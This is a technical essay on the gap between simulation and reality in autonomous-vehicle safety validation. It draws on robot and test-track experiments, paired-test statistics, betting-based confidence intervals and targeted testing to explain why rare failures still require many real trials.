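A simulation can match reality closely on average and still have large errors near failures. One reason to expect this is that a small error changes the outcome only when the vehicle is already close to failing. Suppose the simulated distance to a pedestrian is always within 10 centimetres of the real distance. The error makes no difference if the real vehicle passes 2 metres away, but if the real vehicle touches the pedestrian, the simulated one may pass 10 centimetres away, and the simulation misses the failure. The survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues makes a similar point about timing errors, which can change the verdict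 near a braking threshold, whereas better simulated images may not change the vehicle's behaviour.

A simulator's errors can also grow as a vehicle approaches its physical limits. A tyre delivers the braking force that the driver or software requests until it reaches the limit of its grip. Suppose the simulator assumes a friction coefficient of 0.8, but the real road is wet and the coefficient is 0.5. In ordinary driving, the vehicle brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared. Both roads provide enough grip for this, so the simulated and real vehicles both need 48 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour. In an emergency stop at full grip, the simulated vehicle needs about 12 metres and the real one about 20.

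Calibrating the simulator with records of uneventful driving would not reveal this error. Any friction coefficient above about 0.2 reproduces gentle braking perfectly, so the records cannot show which of these values is right. They can help check other quantities, such as the delay between a brake command and the first braking force, which affects both gentle and emergency stops. Agreement in ordinary conditions is therefore evidence about the parts of the simulator that ordinary trips test.

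When a camera faces a low sun, parts of the image reach maximum brightness and lose all detail. A developer with few recordings of such light will find it hard to check whether the simulated camera loses the same detail. Contact causes a different problem, because forces change abruptly when two objects touch, and a small error in position just before contact can lead to very different motion afterwards.

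People's reactions are even harder to model. A recording shows how other road users responded to what the real car did. If the simulated car swerves where the real car drove straight on, the recording cannot show how a cyclist behind it would have reacted. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in their survey that a learned simulator can match recorded observations and still be wrong once the driving system departs from the recorded path.

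The physics behind the tyre example is well understood, although the size of the error depends on the vehicle and the road. Simulators plausibly model glare, contact and human reactions less accurately near failures, but measurements would be needed to show how much each contributes to m. Experiments have so far tested only a few of these causes, mostly on small robots.

### A robot arm and a small racing car

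Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, tried to predict failures of two physical robots. The first was an arm that pushes a T-shaped block to a target. They simulated the task from 900 starting positions of the block at each of several levels of random disturbance. They trained a statistical model on these simulations to predict whether a run from a given position would fail, and compared its predictions with 20 random runs of the real arm.

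The simulation correctly predicted 10 of the 11 real successes (91%) but only 1 of the 9 real failures (11%). The main cause was that the simulator moved the tip of the arm freely in a plane, without accounting for how far the real arm can reach. Contact between the arm and the block, another plausible cause, does not appear to have been the main problem.

The second robot was a model racing car that followed a winding path. Parashar and colleagues varied the car's speed and the width of the path. The model trained on simulation predicted all the successes in 20 real test runs but only 36% of the failures. The simulation used a simple steering model that is accurate at low speeds. At higher speeds, the real tyres slipped sideways, and the car began to fail at a much lower speed than the simulation predicted. This is direct evidence for the tyre mechanism, although on a very small vehicle.

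Adding a few real runs improved the predictions of failure. Parashar and colleagues used 20 runs for the arm and 30 for the car, all chosen from conditions in which the simulation predicted success. After the first batch, they updated the model with each new result and picked the next test from the region still predicted to be safe, far from earlier tests. The share of failures predicted correctly rose from 11% to 89% for the arm and from 36% to 100% for the car. For the arm, accuracy on successes fell from 91% to 82%.

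This is encouraging for anyone who wants to correct a simulator with little real data, but the arm failed often, in nearly half of the random test runs. Its failures also depended on only two numbers, the coordinates of the block, so one real failure gave the model a lot of information about neighbouring positions. A vehicle that fails once in a million trips would be very unlikely to fail in twenty runs.

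### Four ways to test the same small car

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) compared easy and difficult conditions in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They drove a small car with a camera and a laser distance sensor (lidar) around indoor tracks, then repeated the tests in pure simulation and in two mixtures of simulation and reality. In the "vehicle-in-the-loop" tests, the real car moved around the track but received simulated sensor data. In the "mixed-reality" tests, it received real sensor data with simulated objects added.

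The car used either a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering commands or a modular system that detected obstacles with lidar and planned a path. In the easy scenario, the obstacles stood on straight sections with a clear view. In the difficult scenario, one obstacle stood on a bend and another just after it. In the third, the car drove in an unfamiliar room. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

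| Scenario and driving system | Real failures | Pure simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, camera | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy, lidar | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Difficult, camera | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Difficult, lidar | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, camera | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room, lidar | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

A developer who had tested only the easy scenario would have found complete agreement between simulation and reality for both systems. In the difficult scenario, the simulation produced five camera system failures that did not happen in reality and none of the lidar system's four real failures. Simulation errors near failure can therefore make a system look either more or less safe than it is, so a correction that adds a safety factor to the simulated failure rate could be wrong in either direction.

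To find out why the simulation missed the lidar failures, the team gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles instead of the lidar's detections. The real car then completed all eight runs, and the distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. The failures therefore came from perception, which worked better in the simulator than on the real car.

Other errors in the simulator were large but harmless in the easy scenario. Given the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30% further than the real one, and its turning radius was 45% too small in left turns. Both driving systems corrected their course while driving, and neither failed any of the easy runs. Measuring errors in the car's motion would have been a poor way to predict which failures the simulator missed.

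The experiment has three to eight runs per case, with a slow car indoors, so it cannot show how often a full-size vehicle's simulator misses failures. It is useful mainly because the same simulator, with the same car and track, agreed with reality in one scenario and failed completely in another.

### A cheap simulator against a detailed one

Real failures are too few for large comparisons, but a detailed simulator can stand in for reality when testing another simulator. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) used detailed simulators as the reference for ones that ran 1.8 to 4 times faster. The faster simulators simplified vehicle motion and gave the driving software the true positions of other road users, whereas in some of the detailed ones it had to detect them by lidar.

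The team ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator, using two driving systems that have also run on real research vehicles. The simple and detailed simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one system and 62.3% for the other, but nearly all of this agreement was on scenarios without a failure. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, or about ten. The published figures are inconsistent about whether missed failures or false alarms were more common, but however they are interpreted, the simple simulator found at most about a quarter of the failures that the detailed one found.

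The difference was even larger when the team used each simulator to search for failures. In a scenario where another car cut in front of the vehicle, six searches with the simpler simulator, each running about 600 tests, found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches with the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures each in about 320 tests. When a pedestrian crossed the road, the simpler simulator led to 17 confirmed failures per search and the detailed one to 76.

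Sorokin and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict when the two simulators would agree, so that they could run those scenarios only in the simpler one. This approach found about twice as many failures as searching with the detailed simulator alone. To check what it missed, they took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simpler simulator, and for which the classifier had predicted agreement, and ran them in the detailed one. In the pedestrian scenario, 20% of the sampled passes failed in the detailed simulator, and for the second driving system 16% did.

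The search favoured dangerous scenarios, so 20% is not an estimate of how often the less detailed simulator would miss a failure in normal traffic. The detailed simulator may also be wrong about the real vehicle. But the comparison does show that a simulator can agree with a more detailed one on ordinary scenarios and still detect failures very poorly, and it draws on far more failures than any of the physical experiments could provide. The team could train the classifier because it could run the "real" side of each pair as often as it liked.

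### What researchers usually measure

Most research on the reality gap does not measure missed failures. Of the 235 studies in the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 107 compare sensor data or the performance of perception software, such as how many objects it detects, and 96 compare paths, speeds and other driving behaviour. Only 34 report safety outcomes, mostly collision rates, and 8 report how often the system passed a test or how often a human had to take over. A study can belong to several groups.

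Measurements of sensors and behaviour could still help if researchers knew how differences between simulation and reality in these areas affect failures. A difference between real and simulated images must change the vehicle's behaviour before it can change a test's outcome. Lambertenghi and colleagues want future studies to trace this sequence within a single experiment. Only 61 of the studies they surveyed use measurements from more than one of the four main groups (perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), and even those do not necessarily trace the effect from one group to the next.

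Outsiders can rarely get the missing evidence by reanalysing the data, because four in five studies report no public code, data or other material, and only seven report a public dataset. The survey covers peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so companies may have better unpublished evidence.

### What the rules ask of a simulator

Regulators already allow manufacturers to use simulation as part of their safety evidence if they show that the simulation is credible. In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Part 4 of its Annex III sets out principles for assessing the credibility of simulation tools and requirements for documenting them. The European Commission (2026) amended this annex on 3 March 2026. The changes include a new diagram of distances at turnings and crossings and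 a revised rule on managing safety across a manufacturer's suppliers.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which develops international vehicle regulations, has a similar annex in its rules for driver assistance systems that control the car while the driver remains responsible. For automated driving, UNECE's *ADS* (2024), a draft from July, would turn earlier safety guidelines into formal provisions on the credibility of virtual tests.

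Where the manufacturer has to compare simulation with reality matters for setting an upper limit on m. According to the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, UN guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any extrapolation beyond the scenarios compared. As summarised there, neither recommendation specifically calls for comparisons near failures. A manufacturer could compare thousands of uneventful trips and then argue that the simulator is equally accurate in emergencies. The assessor would have to judge that argument, and the survey lists which physical comparisons are sufficient as an open research problem.

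A rule requiring some comparisons near failures would make a bad simulator easier to expose. But the rule alone would not show that m is below 0.8 per million, because the two-worlds proof also applies to staged tests unless the manufacturer knows where the missed failures could lie.

Some rules instead limit what a simulated test is used to show. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, combines virtual tests with physical checks of the simulation model. Its procedure allows the simulated car to perceive its surroundings perfectly, so passing is not evidence of reliable perception, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out. In the indoor experiments with the small car, giving it perfect knowledge of the obstacles eliminated all four lidar failures.

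## What paired tests save when failures are rare

A simulator with errors can still reduce the number of real tests needed. If simulated and real outcomes are correlated, pairing a real trip with a simulated one gives more information about the real failure rate than the real trip alone. The company can then correct the simulator's errors on average without understanding their causes. Supporters of paired tests use this reasoning to deny premise 5. The statistics are sound, and robotics researchers have used them to run fewer real tests, but the reduction depends on how often the real system fails.

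### Correcting a large simulation with a few real trips

Suppose the company wants to know how often its delivery vehicle stops over the line at a junction, a minor failure that happens on about one trip in ten. It drives 1,000 random trips and replays each one in the simulator. The real vehicle overshoots on 100 trips (10.0%) and the simulated vehicle on 120 (12.0%), including 90 trips on which both overshoot. The company then simulates another million trips, and the simulated vehicle overshoots on 12.5% of them.

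On the paired trips, the simulated rate is 2 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from the large simulation's rate gives 10.5%. This estimate is higher than the 10.0% from real driving because, judging by the simulations, the 1,000 paired trips were slightly easier than average.

In general, the estimate is the simulated mean plus the average paired difference:

estimate = (1/k) Σ G′ + (1/n) Σ (F − G)

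F is the outcome of a real trip (1 for a failure, 0 for a success), G is the simulated outcome of the same trip, and n is the number of paired trips. G′ is the outcome of one of k further simulated trips, which the company draws from the same distribution. The first term equals p_S on average and the second equals p_R − p_S, so the estimate is right on average however poor the simulator is.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It is a recent name for an old idea, and Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trace equivalent formulas to survey sampling and to a simulation technique called control variates. A control variate is a cheap quantity that varies together with an expensive one. Its users multiply it by a weight, β, so that a weak simulator has less influence:

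estimate = (1/k) Σ βG′ + (1/n) Σ (F − βG)

Setting β = 1 gives the first formula, and setting β = 0 ignores the simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply the method to robots and self-driving cars. They prove that with the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (1 − [k/(k + n)] × ρ²) × Var(F)

The variance describes how much the estimate would scatter if the company repeated the programme many times. Var(F) is the variance of a single real outcome, and ρ is the correlation between F and G, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Real testing alone has a variance of Var(F)/n. As k grows, the fraction k/(k + n) approaches 1, so even unlimited simulation can't reduce the variance below (1 − ρ²) × Var(F)/n. At that limit, one paired trip is as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) unpaired ones.

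In the junction example, ρ² is 0.64. With the best weight, β ≈ 0.74, the 1,000 paired trips are as informative as about 2,800 real trips without a simulator. With β = 1, they are as informative as about 2,300.

### Recall and precision

For failures, the correlation has a simple meaning. Recall is the share of real failures that the simulator also shows, b/p_R, where b is the probability that both systems fail. Precision is the share of simulated failures that are real, b/p_S. The squared correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes is

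ρ² = (b − p_R p_S)² / [p_R(1 − p_R) × p_S(1 − p_S)]

When failures are rare, 1 − p_R and 1 − p_S are almost 1. The product p_R p_S is also negligible next to b, unless the simulator does hardly better than chance. This leaves

ρ² ≈ b²/(p_R p_S) = (b/p_R) × (b/p_S) = recall × precision

| Recall | Precision | ρ² | Remaining variance | Unpaired trips that one paired trip is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
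| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 19% | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 2% | 50 |

The values assume unlimited simulation. If a simulator reproduces half the real failures (a recall of 0.5) and half the failures it shows are real (a precision of 0.5), it reduces the variance by only a quarter. Reducing the variance to a fifth requires recall and precision of about 0.9 each.

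Experiments from the previous sections give an idea of realistic values. Sorokin and colleagues' simple simulator found at most about a quarter of the failures that their detailed one found, so even with perfect precision it would have reduced the variance by no more than about a quarter. Failures were common in the other experiments, so their savings have to be calculated with the exact formula. In the track tests by Fremont and colleagues, real and simulated outcomes had a correlation of 0.61, which makes a paired run worth 1.6 unpaired ones. For the robot arm that Parashar and colleagues tested, the correlation between predicted and real failures was about 0.03, too low to save anything. None of these samples is representative of a full-size vehicle in ordinary use.

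### The limit of a factor of two

The saving is small whenever the simulator is wrong at least as often as the real system fails. The simulator is wrong with probability m + a, and the real system fails with probability b + m. If

m + a ≥ b + m

then a ≥ b, so false alarms are at least as frequent as joint failures. Precision, b/(a + b), is then at most one half. Since recall can't exceed 1, ρ² is at most about one half, and a paired trip is worth at most two unpaired ones.

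Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove an exact version of this limit for a different application. They study language models that grade other models' answers, with a small number of reliable human labels to correct the grader. The human label corresponds to the real outcome, and the model's grade to the simulated one. Their theorem applies if the grade and the label agree at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the score of the model under evaluation. Here, the score is 1 − p_R and the agreement is 1 − m − a, so the second condition is m + a ≥ p_R. The first condition excludes graders that are wrong most of the time, since a grader that is almost always wrong is as informative as one that is almost always right. For rare failures, any usable simulator satisfies this first condition.

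The theorem holds for both common and rare failures, but the limit is stricter when failures are common. If the real system fails on 10% of trips and the simulator is also wrong on 10% of trips, the best possible factor is 1.8. The factor approaches 2 only as failures become rare, with a simulator that reproduces every real failure and adds one false alarm for each.

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than the control variate with its best weight, so switching to another unbiased estimator cannot avoid the limit. The proof assumes that the paired cases are a random sample and that the estimator uses only the outcomes, without a model of how they depend on the case. An estimator that uses prior knowledge, or a tester who chooses the cases instead of sampling them at random, could do better.

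In their experiments, the factor stayed below two on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and on a test of chatbot answers, except when strong models graded a much weaker one. In those cases, agreement was well above the score and the condition did not hold.

If the simulator makes fewer errors, say ε for every real failure, they prove that the saving is at most a factor of 2/ε. For rare failures, the recall and precision formula gives a slightly stricter limit of 1 + 1/ε, which a simulator reaches if all its errors are false alarms. A tenfold saving therefore requires at most one error, whether a false alarm or a missed failure, for every nine real failures. If the delivery vehicle really fails 0.2 times per million trips, its simulator could be wrong on at most one trip in 45 million. Even a saving of more than twofold requires fewer than one error per 5 million trips.

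High agreement is again a poor guide to how much pairing saves. If a vehicle rarely fails, and fails equally often in reality and in simulation but never on the same trip, the two agree on nearly every trip, yet their correlation is practically zero and pairing saves nothing. Dorner and colleagues describe an equivalent case, in which the grader has no bias but the evaluator doesn't know this and has to measure the bias. They find this as hard as measuring the true score directly, which is the same conclusion the five premises reach from a different starting point.

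### Confirming the recall takes real failures

A company that plans on a fivefold saving has to assume that recall and precision are both about 0.9. It can check precision with relatively few tests by staging simulated failures in reality. To check recall, it needs real failures, because recall is the share of real failures that the simulation also predicts.

If the recall is 0.9 or lower, the probability that the simulator reproduces all of r real failures is at most 0.9^r, which first drops below 5% at r = 29. To confirm a recall above 0.9 with 95% confidence, the company therefore needs at least 29 real failures, and the simulator must reproduce every one. Collecting 29 failures would take an average of 29 million trips at the regulator's limit of one failure per million trips, or 145 million at a real rate of 0.2 per million. By then, the company could estimate the real failure rate without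 any simulator, with a standard error of about 19%.

Confirming a better simulator takes more real failures. The company needs 5 to show that recall is above 0.5, and 299 to show that it is above 0.99. When recall and precision are equal and high, the number of real failures needed is about six times the savings factor the company hopes for.

The same difficulty appears if the company carries out the programme. Suppose it wants to estimate a real rate of 0.2 per million with a standard error of 20%. Direct testing takes 125 million trips, in which the company can expect 25 failures. If the simulator has a recall and precision of 0.9, about 24 million paired trips give the same standard error in theory. The company can expect about five real failures in those trips. If the simulator reproduces all five, the company can claim with 95% confidence only that the recall is above 0.55, which supports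 a saving of about twofold. If the simulator misses one, the lower limit drops to 0.34.

The estimate is right on average for every simulator, even if the recall is unknown, but the confidence interval around it works only if the recall is known. In the two-worlds proof, the simulator is perfect in world A, and in world B it misses failures with a probability of just over 0.8 per million. Suppose the company uses β = 1 and has simulated enough trips to know p_S exactly. In world A every paired difference is zero, so the estimate is always 0.2 per million, its variance is zero, and the formula gives an infinite saving.

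In world B the real rate is just over 1.0 per million. There is a 45% chance that a million paired trips contain no missed failure. The differences are then all zero here too, and the company again estimates 0.2 per million. A margin of error calculated from the scatter of the differences would be zero, even though the estimate is about a fifth of the real rate. The estimate would be right on average over many repetitions of the test programme, but the company runs it only once, and a single missed failure in those million trips would raise its estimate to 1.2 per million.

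Choosing the weight β also requires real data, because the best β depends on the covariance between real and simulated outcomes, which the company has to estimate from the same scarce real trips. In the version that Mani and colleagues analyse most fully, the user splits the real data into halves, estimates β on each half and applies it to the other, then averages the two results. They calculated that the averaged estimate is worse than one from the real data alone if the average squared error in the estimated covariance exceeds the square of the true covariance.

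For scores that follow a bell curve, this rarely matters. With 60 paired tests, the method improves on direct averaging if the correlation is above about 0.19. For rare failures, the covariance is about b, and information about it comes almost entirely from trips on which both systems fail. The formula then implies that the method does worse than direct averaging if the company expects fewer than about two joint failures in its paired trips. With b at 0.18 per million, the company would need about 11 million paired trips to expect two joint failures, so with only 3 million it would get a better estimate by leaving the simulator out.

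Estimating β and the final result from the same trips can also make the margin of error misleading. Mani and colleagues show that the usual formula then always gives an interval at least as narrow as the one from direct testing, even when the estimate is worse. In their test on protein data, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.81. With 20 labelled examples, the interval contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than the wider interval from direct testing.

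### Savings for distances, speeds and partial success

Most published savings are for quantities measured in every run, such as a distance or a score. Luo and colleagues report the largest saving, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded driving scenes from sensor data. They measured how close the car came to another vehicle. For events at intersections, they combined 138 real recordings, each paired with a simulation, with 781 further simulations. The resulting average closest distance was as precise as one from 807 real recordings, nearly six times as many as they used.

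The correlation between real and simulated distances was 0.995. With unlimited simulation, the formula would allow a roughly hundredfold saving, so the number of extra simulations limited the saving here. On curved roads, with 75 pairs and 423 further simulations, the variance for the same measure fell by 69.5%.

These results are for the average distance, which is little help in estimating how often the distance reaches zero. Luo and colleagues write in a footnote that measuring tail metrics, which describe rare extreme outcomes, and targeting known failure modes are critical but outside the focus of their work. They list tail risk as a topic for future research.

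Another of their tests used a measure closer to a failure. They compared a planning-software simulator in which other road users follow fixed paths with one that needs more compute, in which road users react. For the event that a car at an intersection comes within one second of a collision, the correlation between the two was about 0.43. This limits the reduction in variance to about 18%, however many fixed-path simulations the tester runs. Training a model to predict the reactive simulator's result from several fixed-path measurements and features of the scene improved the correlation, which is one way to exceed the limit for estimators that use only the outcomes.

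The training also uses up paired tests. In a third experiment, a four-legged robot had to walk at a requested speed. The experiment used 200 real runs and 400 extra simulations. The correlation between real and simulated speed errors was 0.07, so pairing saved nothing. A trained model raised the correlation to 0.62, but because 40 or 50 of the pairs went into training, the variance of the final estimate fell by only about 6%.

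*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses intervals that remain valid for small samples. Its method, SureSim, sets β = 1 and replaces the margin based on observed scatter with a strict statistical bound. They tested a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen objects, using 60 paired evaluations and a 90% confidence level.

| Control software and starting positions | Correlation | Real trials saved |
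|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object, five positions | 0.72 | over 25% |
| Trained on several objects, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| Trained on several objects, three positions | about −0.05 | none |

By the variance formula, a correlation of 0.72 could reduce the number of trials needed by nearly half. The actual reduction was smaller, probably because a strict interval for a small sample has to be wider and because β = 1 is not the best weight. In the third case, the robot did well from all the remaining positions, so its real scores varied little, and the simulator could not predict the small differences.

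The arm received partial credit, such as half a point for grasping an object without placing it. To raise the correlation, Badithela and colleagues also averaged many simulated runs from slightly different starting positions. They expected little correlation from pairing one real run with one simulated run and comparing only success or failure. For a serious failure on the road, the company usually has only one such comparison.

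They also tested the control-variate method of Luo and colleagues, using two versions of a simulator with a correlation of about 0.97, to check its intervals against a known answer. Their results suggest that these intervals contain the true value less often as the number of simulations grows. It is therefore worth checking how the tester calculated a very narrow interval, even for common outcomes.

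### Betting on the real outcome

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulation without pairing any trips. To test the claim that the real failure rate is p, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim before each real trial. If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. If it reaches 20, the tester can therefore reject the claim with 95% confidence. The final interval contains every value of p that the tester has not rejected.

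The simulators only help decide how much to bet. Each simulator in a large collection predicts the average result and its variation, and those whose predictions fit the real outcomes get more weight in choosing the next bet. Poor simulators lead to poor bets and a wide interval, but they can't make the interval invalid.

Chen and Weng tested the method on artificial data, a humanoid robot following commands, a mobile robot arm locating a target, and a four-legged robot hit by a pendulum. On average, their intervals were about 52% narrower than those of nine other methods. They were about 32% narrower with at most 30 real samples, and about 10% narrower with at most 10.

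Part of this gain comes from efficient betting rather than knowledge of the robot. Chen and Weng had no matching simulations for the arm and the four-legged robot, so they gave the method a collection of artificial probability distributions. It still outperformed the other methods. For the humanoid robot, three variants of a physics simulator did about as well overall as the much larger artificial collections, and better with few samples.

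For rare failures, the rules of the bet determine how much a simulator can contribute. After each trial, the gambler's money changes by the factor

1 + λ(y − p)

where y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and λ is the stake. A gambler who expects fewer failures than claimed chooses a negative λ. It must stay above −1/(1 − p), because otherwise a failure would leave the gambler in debt. After a success, the factor is 1 − λp, so even at the limit it can't exceed

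1 + p/(1 − p) = 1/(1 − p)

After n trials without a failure, the gambler therefore has at most 1/(1 − p)^n units. Setting this equal to 20 gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

This is the equation behind the rule of three. To reject a rate of one failure per million trips, the gambler needs about 3 million trips without a failure, even with a perfect simulator. In practice the method needs slightly more, because Chen and Weng keep the stake a little below the limit.

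The simulator can still influence how cautiously the gambler bets. At the maximum stake, a single failure takes all the money, and no later success can win it back. If the gambler trusts the simulated rate of 0.2 per million and tests the claim of one per million, the stake with the fastest average growth is about −0.8. Rejecting the claim then takes 3.75 million trips without a failure, or about 5.8 million with one failure, because a failure leaves only a fifth of the money. Direct testing with a number of trips fixed in advance needs about 4.7 million if there is one failure. In return for the extra trips, the company can check the result at any time and stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

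Betting on paired differences, as SureSim does, doesn't remove the limit either. If real and simulated outcomes agree on all n trips, the lowest upper limit such bets can give for p_R − p_S is again about 3/n. Adding p_S to get a limit on p_R then gives a higher value than the limit from n real trips without failures alone.

### Which failure rates pairing can help to measure

Whether pairing is worthwhile depends mainly on how many real failures the company can expect within its budget. Suppose the budget covers 100,000 real trips.

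| Event | Frequency | Expected number in 100,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Stops over the line | 1 in 10 | 10,000 |
| Brakes harshly without need | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| Scrapes a kerb | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Serious failure at the permitted limit | 1 in a million | 0.1 |

For harsh braking, the company can both use the simulator and check it. If the simulator reproduces 90 of 100 real events, and 90 of its 100 simulated events match real ones, recall and precision are each at least 0.83 with 95% confidence. With these bounds, the 100,000 paired trips can replace about 300,000 unpaired ones. Continuous measurements, such as the average distance to other vehicles, need far fewer trips because every trip helps estimate the correlation.

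From one kerb scrape, the company can't tell whether its simulator reproduces nearly all scrapes or only half. It will most likely see no serious failures, and its 100,000 agreeing pairs then limit m for such failures to at most about 30 per million. More simulated counterparts for ordinary trips don't help until a serious failure happens that the simulator also shows. The company would have to find real tests in which serious failures are much more common than on the road.

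## Testing the real system where the simulator predicts danger

A simulator can help find such tests. In the running example, every simulated failure happens when a child runs out between parked cars in low sun, which occurs on one real trip in 10,000. Instead of waiting for this event on the road, the company could stage it a thousand times with the real vehicle. This is an objection to premise 4, the claim that showing that m is at most M takes about 3/M real trials.

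### Splitting the failure rate in two

Let A, the danger zone, be the set of scenarios in which the simulator predicts danger. The real failure rate is then the sum of a part inside A and a part outside it:

p_R = P(A) × P(fail given A) + P(not A) × P(fail given not A)

Zhao and colleagues write the same sum for any number of scenario types, each with its own failure probability and share of actual use.

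Suppose the company stages 1,000 scenarios from A and the vehicle never fails. By the rule of three, it fails in at most 0.3% of such scenarios. Since they occur in one trip in 10,000, they contribute at most 0.3 failures per million trips. The company would have to drive about 10 million ordinary trips to encounter 1,000 of these scenarios, so staging them reduces the number of tests by a factor of 10,000, or 1/P(A).

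The company needs real records to find out how often A occurs, and it has to draw the thousand tests at random from A. If engineers instead pick convenient speeds and distances for the child, the tests do not justify the 0.3% limit.

If the real vehicle fails as often as the simulated one, in one of every 500 such events, it has only a 14% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. The expected number of failures is two, which would raise the limit to 0.63 per million. If the company ran 10,000 tests instead and saw 20 failures, the limit would be 0.29 per million. Running 10,000 tests is expensive, but it takes far less work than driving millions of trips.

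The part outside A is harder to bound because it covers almost all trips. To show that failures there contribute at most 0.5 per million, the company needs about 6 million ordinary trips without a failure. The two limits add up to 0.8 per million, which meets the requirement, but direct testing needs only 3 million trips without a failure. Even if the company proved that the vehicle never fails inside A, it would still have to drive those 3 million trips, because failures outside A alone could reach the required limit.

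Targeted testing therefore reduces the driving only if the company assumes that the real vehicle does not fail in the scenarios outside A, where the simulated vehicle keeps a wide margin. Those scenarios then add nothing to the failure rate, and 300 staged tests without a failure are enough to meet the limit of one per million.

### How wide the margin has to be

The assumption follows from a limit on the simulator's error. Suppose that the simulated margin never exceeds the real margin by more than d, though it may fall short by any amount. When the real vehicle fails, its margin is zero or less, so the simulated margin in the same scenario is at most d. If A contains every scenario with a simulated margin of d or less, it contains every real failure.

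A larger d is easier to defend but makes A larger. The number of clean tests needed inside A is 3 × P(A) divided by the permitted failure rate:

| Share of trips in A | Clean tests needed for a limit of one per million |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 300,000 |
| All trips | 3 million |

A delivery vehicle in narrow streets passes within a metre of a parked car on nearly every trip. If d is one metre and the margin is the distance to any obstacle, almost every trip belongs to A and the saving disappears. The company therefore needs a small d and a reason to believe that no error exceeds it.

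### Using the largest gap seen so far

One way to find d is to measure the gap between simulation and reality in n real trials and take the largest value. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) did this for small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot. They sent each robot to random positions, gave it random commands, and compared its position and heading one time step later with a simple model's prediction.

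By the rule of three, the probability that a new comparison gives a larger gap than any of the n seen so far is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That limit is 0.5% for the wheeled robots' 600 comparisons and 3% for the four-legged robot's 100.

Akella and colleagues then added random errors to the model, up to the size of the largest gap, and looked for control software that still got the robot to its goal without hitting obstacles. This software succeeded in all 40 reported runs on the real wheeled robots and all 10 on the real four-legged one. At 95% confidence, these results rule out failure probabilities above 7% for the wheeled robots and 26% for the four-legged one.

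The limit on the gap applies to a single time step, and a run could last 200 steps. If each step had an independent 0.5% chance of exceeding the limit, 63% of runs would contain at least one such step. An error above the limit may not cause a failure, but the guarantee does not cover it. The guarantee also applies to random positions and commands, and may not hold for those that occur in an actual task.

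The delivery company can avoid the problem with time steps by comparing the margins of whole trips. If it takes the largest gap from 10,000 paired trips, up to 300 trips per million may still have a larger gap, as with the largest discrepancy in the section on quantile curves. Reducing that to 0.5 per million takes 6 million paired trips, the same number that the assumption was meant to save.

For the vehicle with salt on its camera, 10,000 paired trips have a 90% chance of including none of the rare trips on which the simulated margin is 1.5 metres too wide. If they include none, the company would set d at 2 centimetres, and all of the vehicle's real failures, 10 per million trips, would lie outside A.

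Engineers can fit a curve to the gaps they have seen and extrapolate to rarer ones only if large gaps have the same causes as the gaps on ordinary trips, such as small differences in timing. If the fitted curve were a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, it would imply that a gap of 1.5 metres practically never occurs. That estimate would leave out gaps caused by salt on the camera, because data from ordinary trips contain no information about them.

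### Simulated cases on a test track

Fremont and colleagues applied this approach to a full-size car on a test track. The track runs were unsafe in 5 of the 8 cases that were unsafe in simulation (62.5%) and safe in 14 of the 15 that were safe in simulation (93.3%). Only 2% of the simulated versions were unsafe, so the team would probably have needed many more runs to see five unsafe ones with randomly chosen versions.

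The 15 runs provide much weaker evidence of safety. Even if they were independent random draws, one failure among them would be compatible with a failure probability of up to 28% in versions that look safe in simulation.

We can also calculate d from the published distances. Here the margin is the smallest distance between car and pedestrian, minus the safety threshold of 2.5 metres. In the one missed failure, the simulated margin was 3.35 metres, the second widest of the seven versions, but the real margin was −0.56 metres, so the simulation overstated the margin by 3.91 metres.

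In the other 22 runs, the simulator overstated the margin by at most 2.66 metres. If the team had calculated d from those runs alone, it would have placed the version that later failed outside the danger zone. With all 23 runs, d is 3.91 metres and the danger zone includes all seven versions, so the team would have had to test them all.

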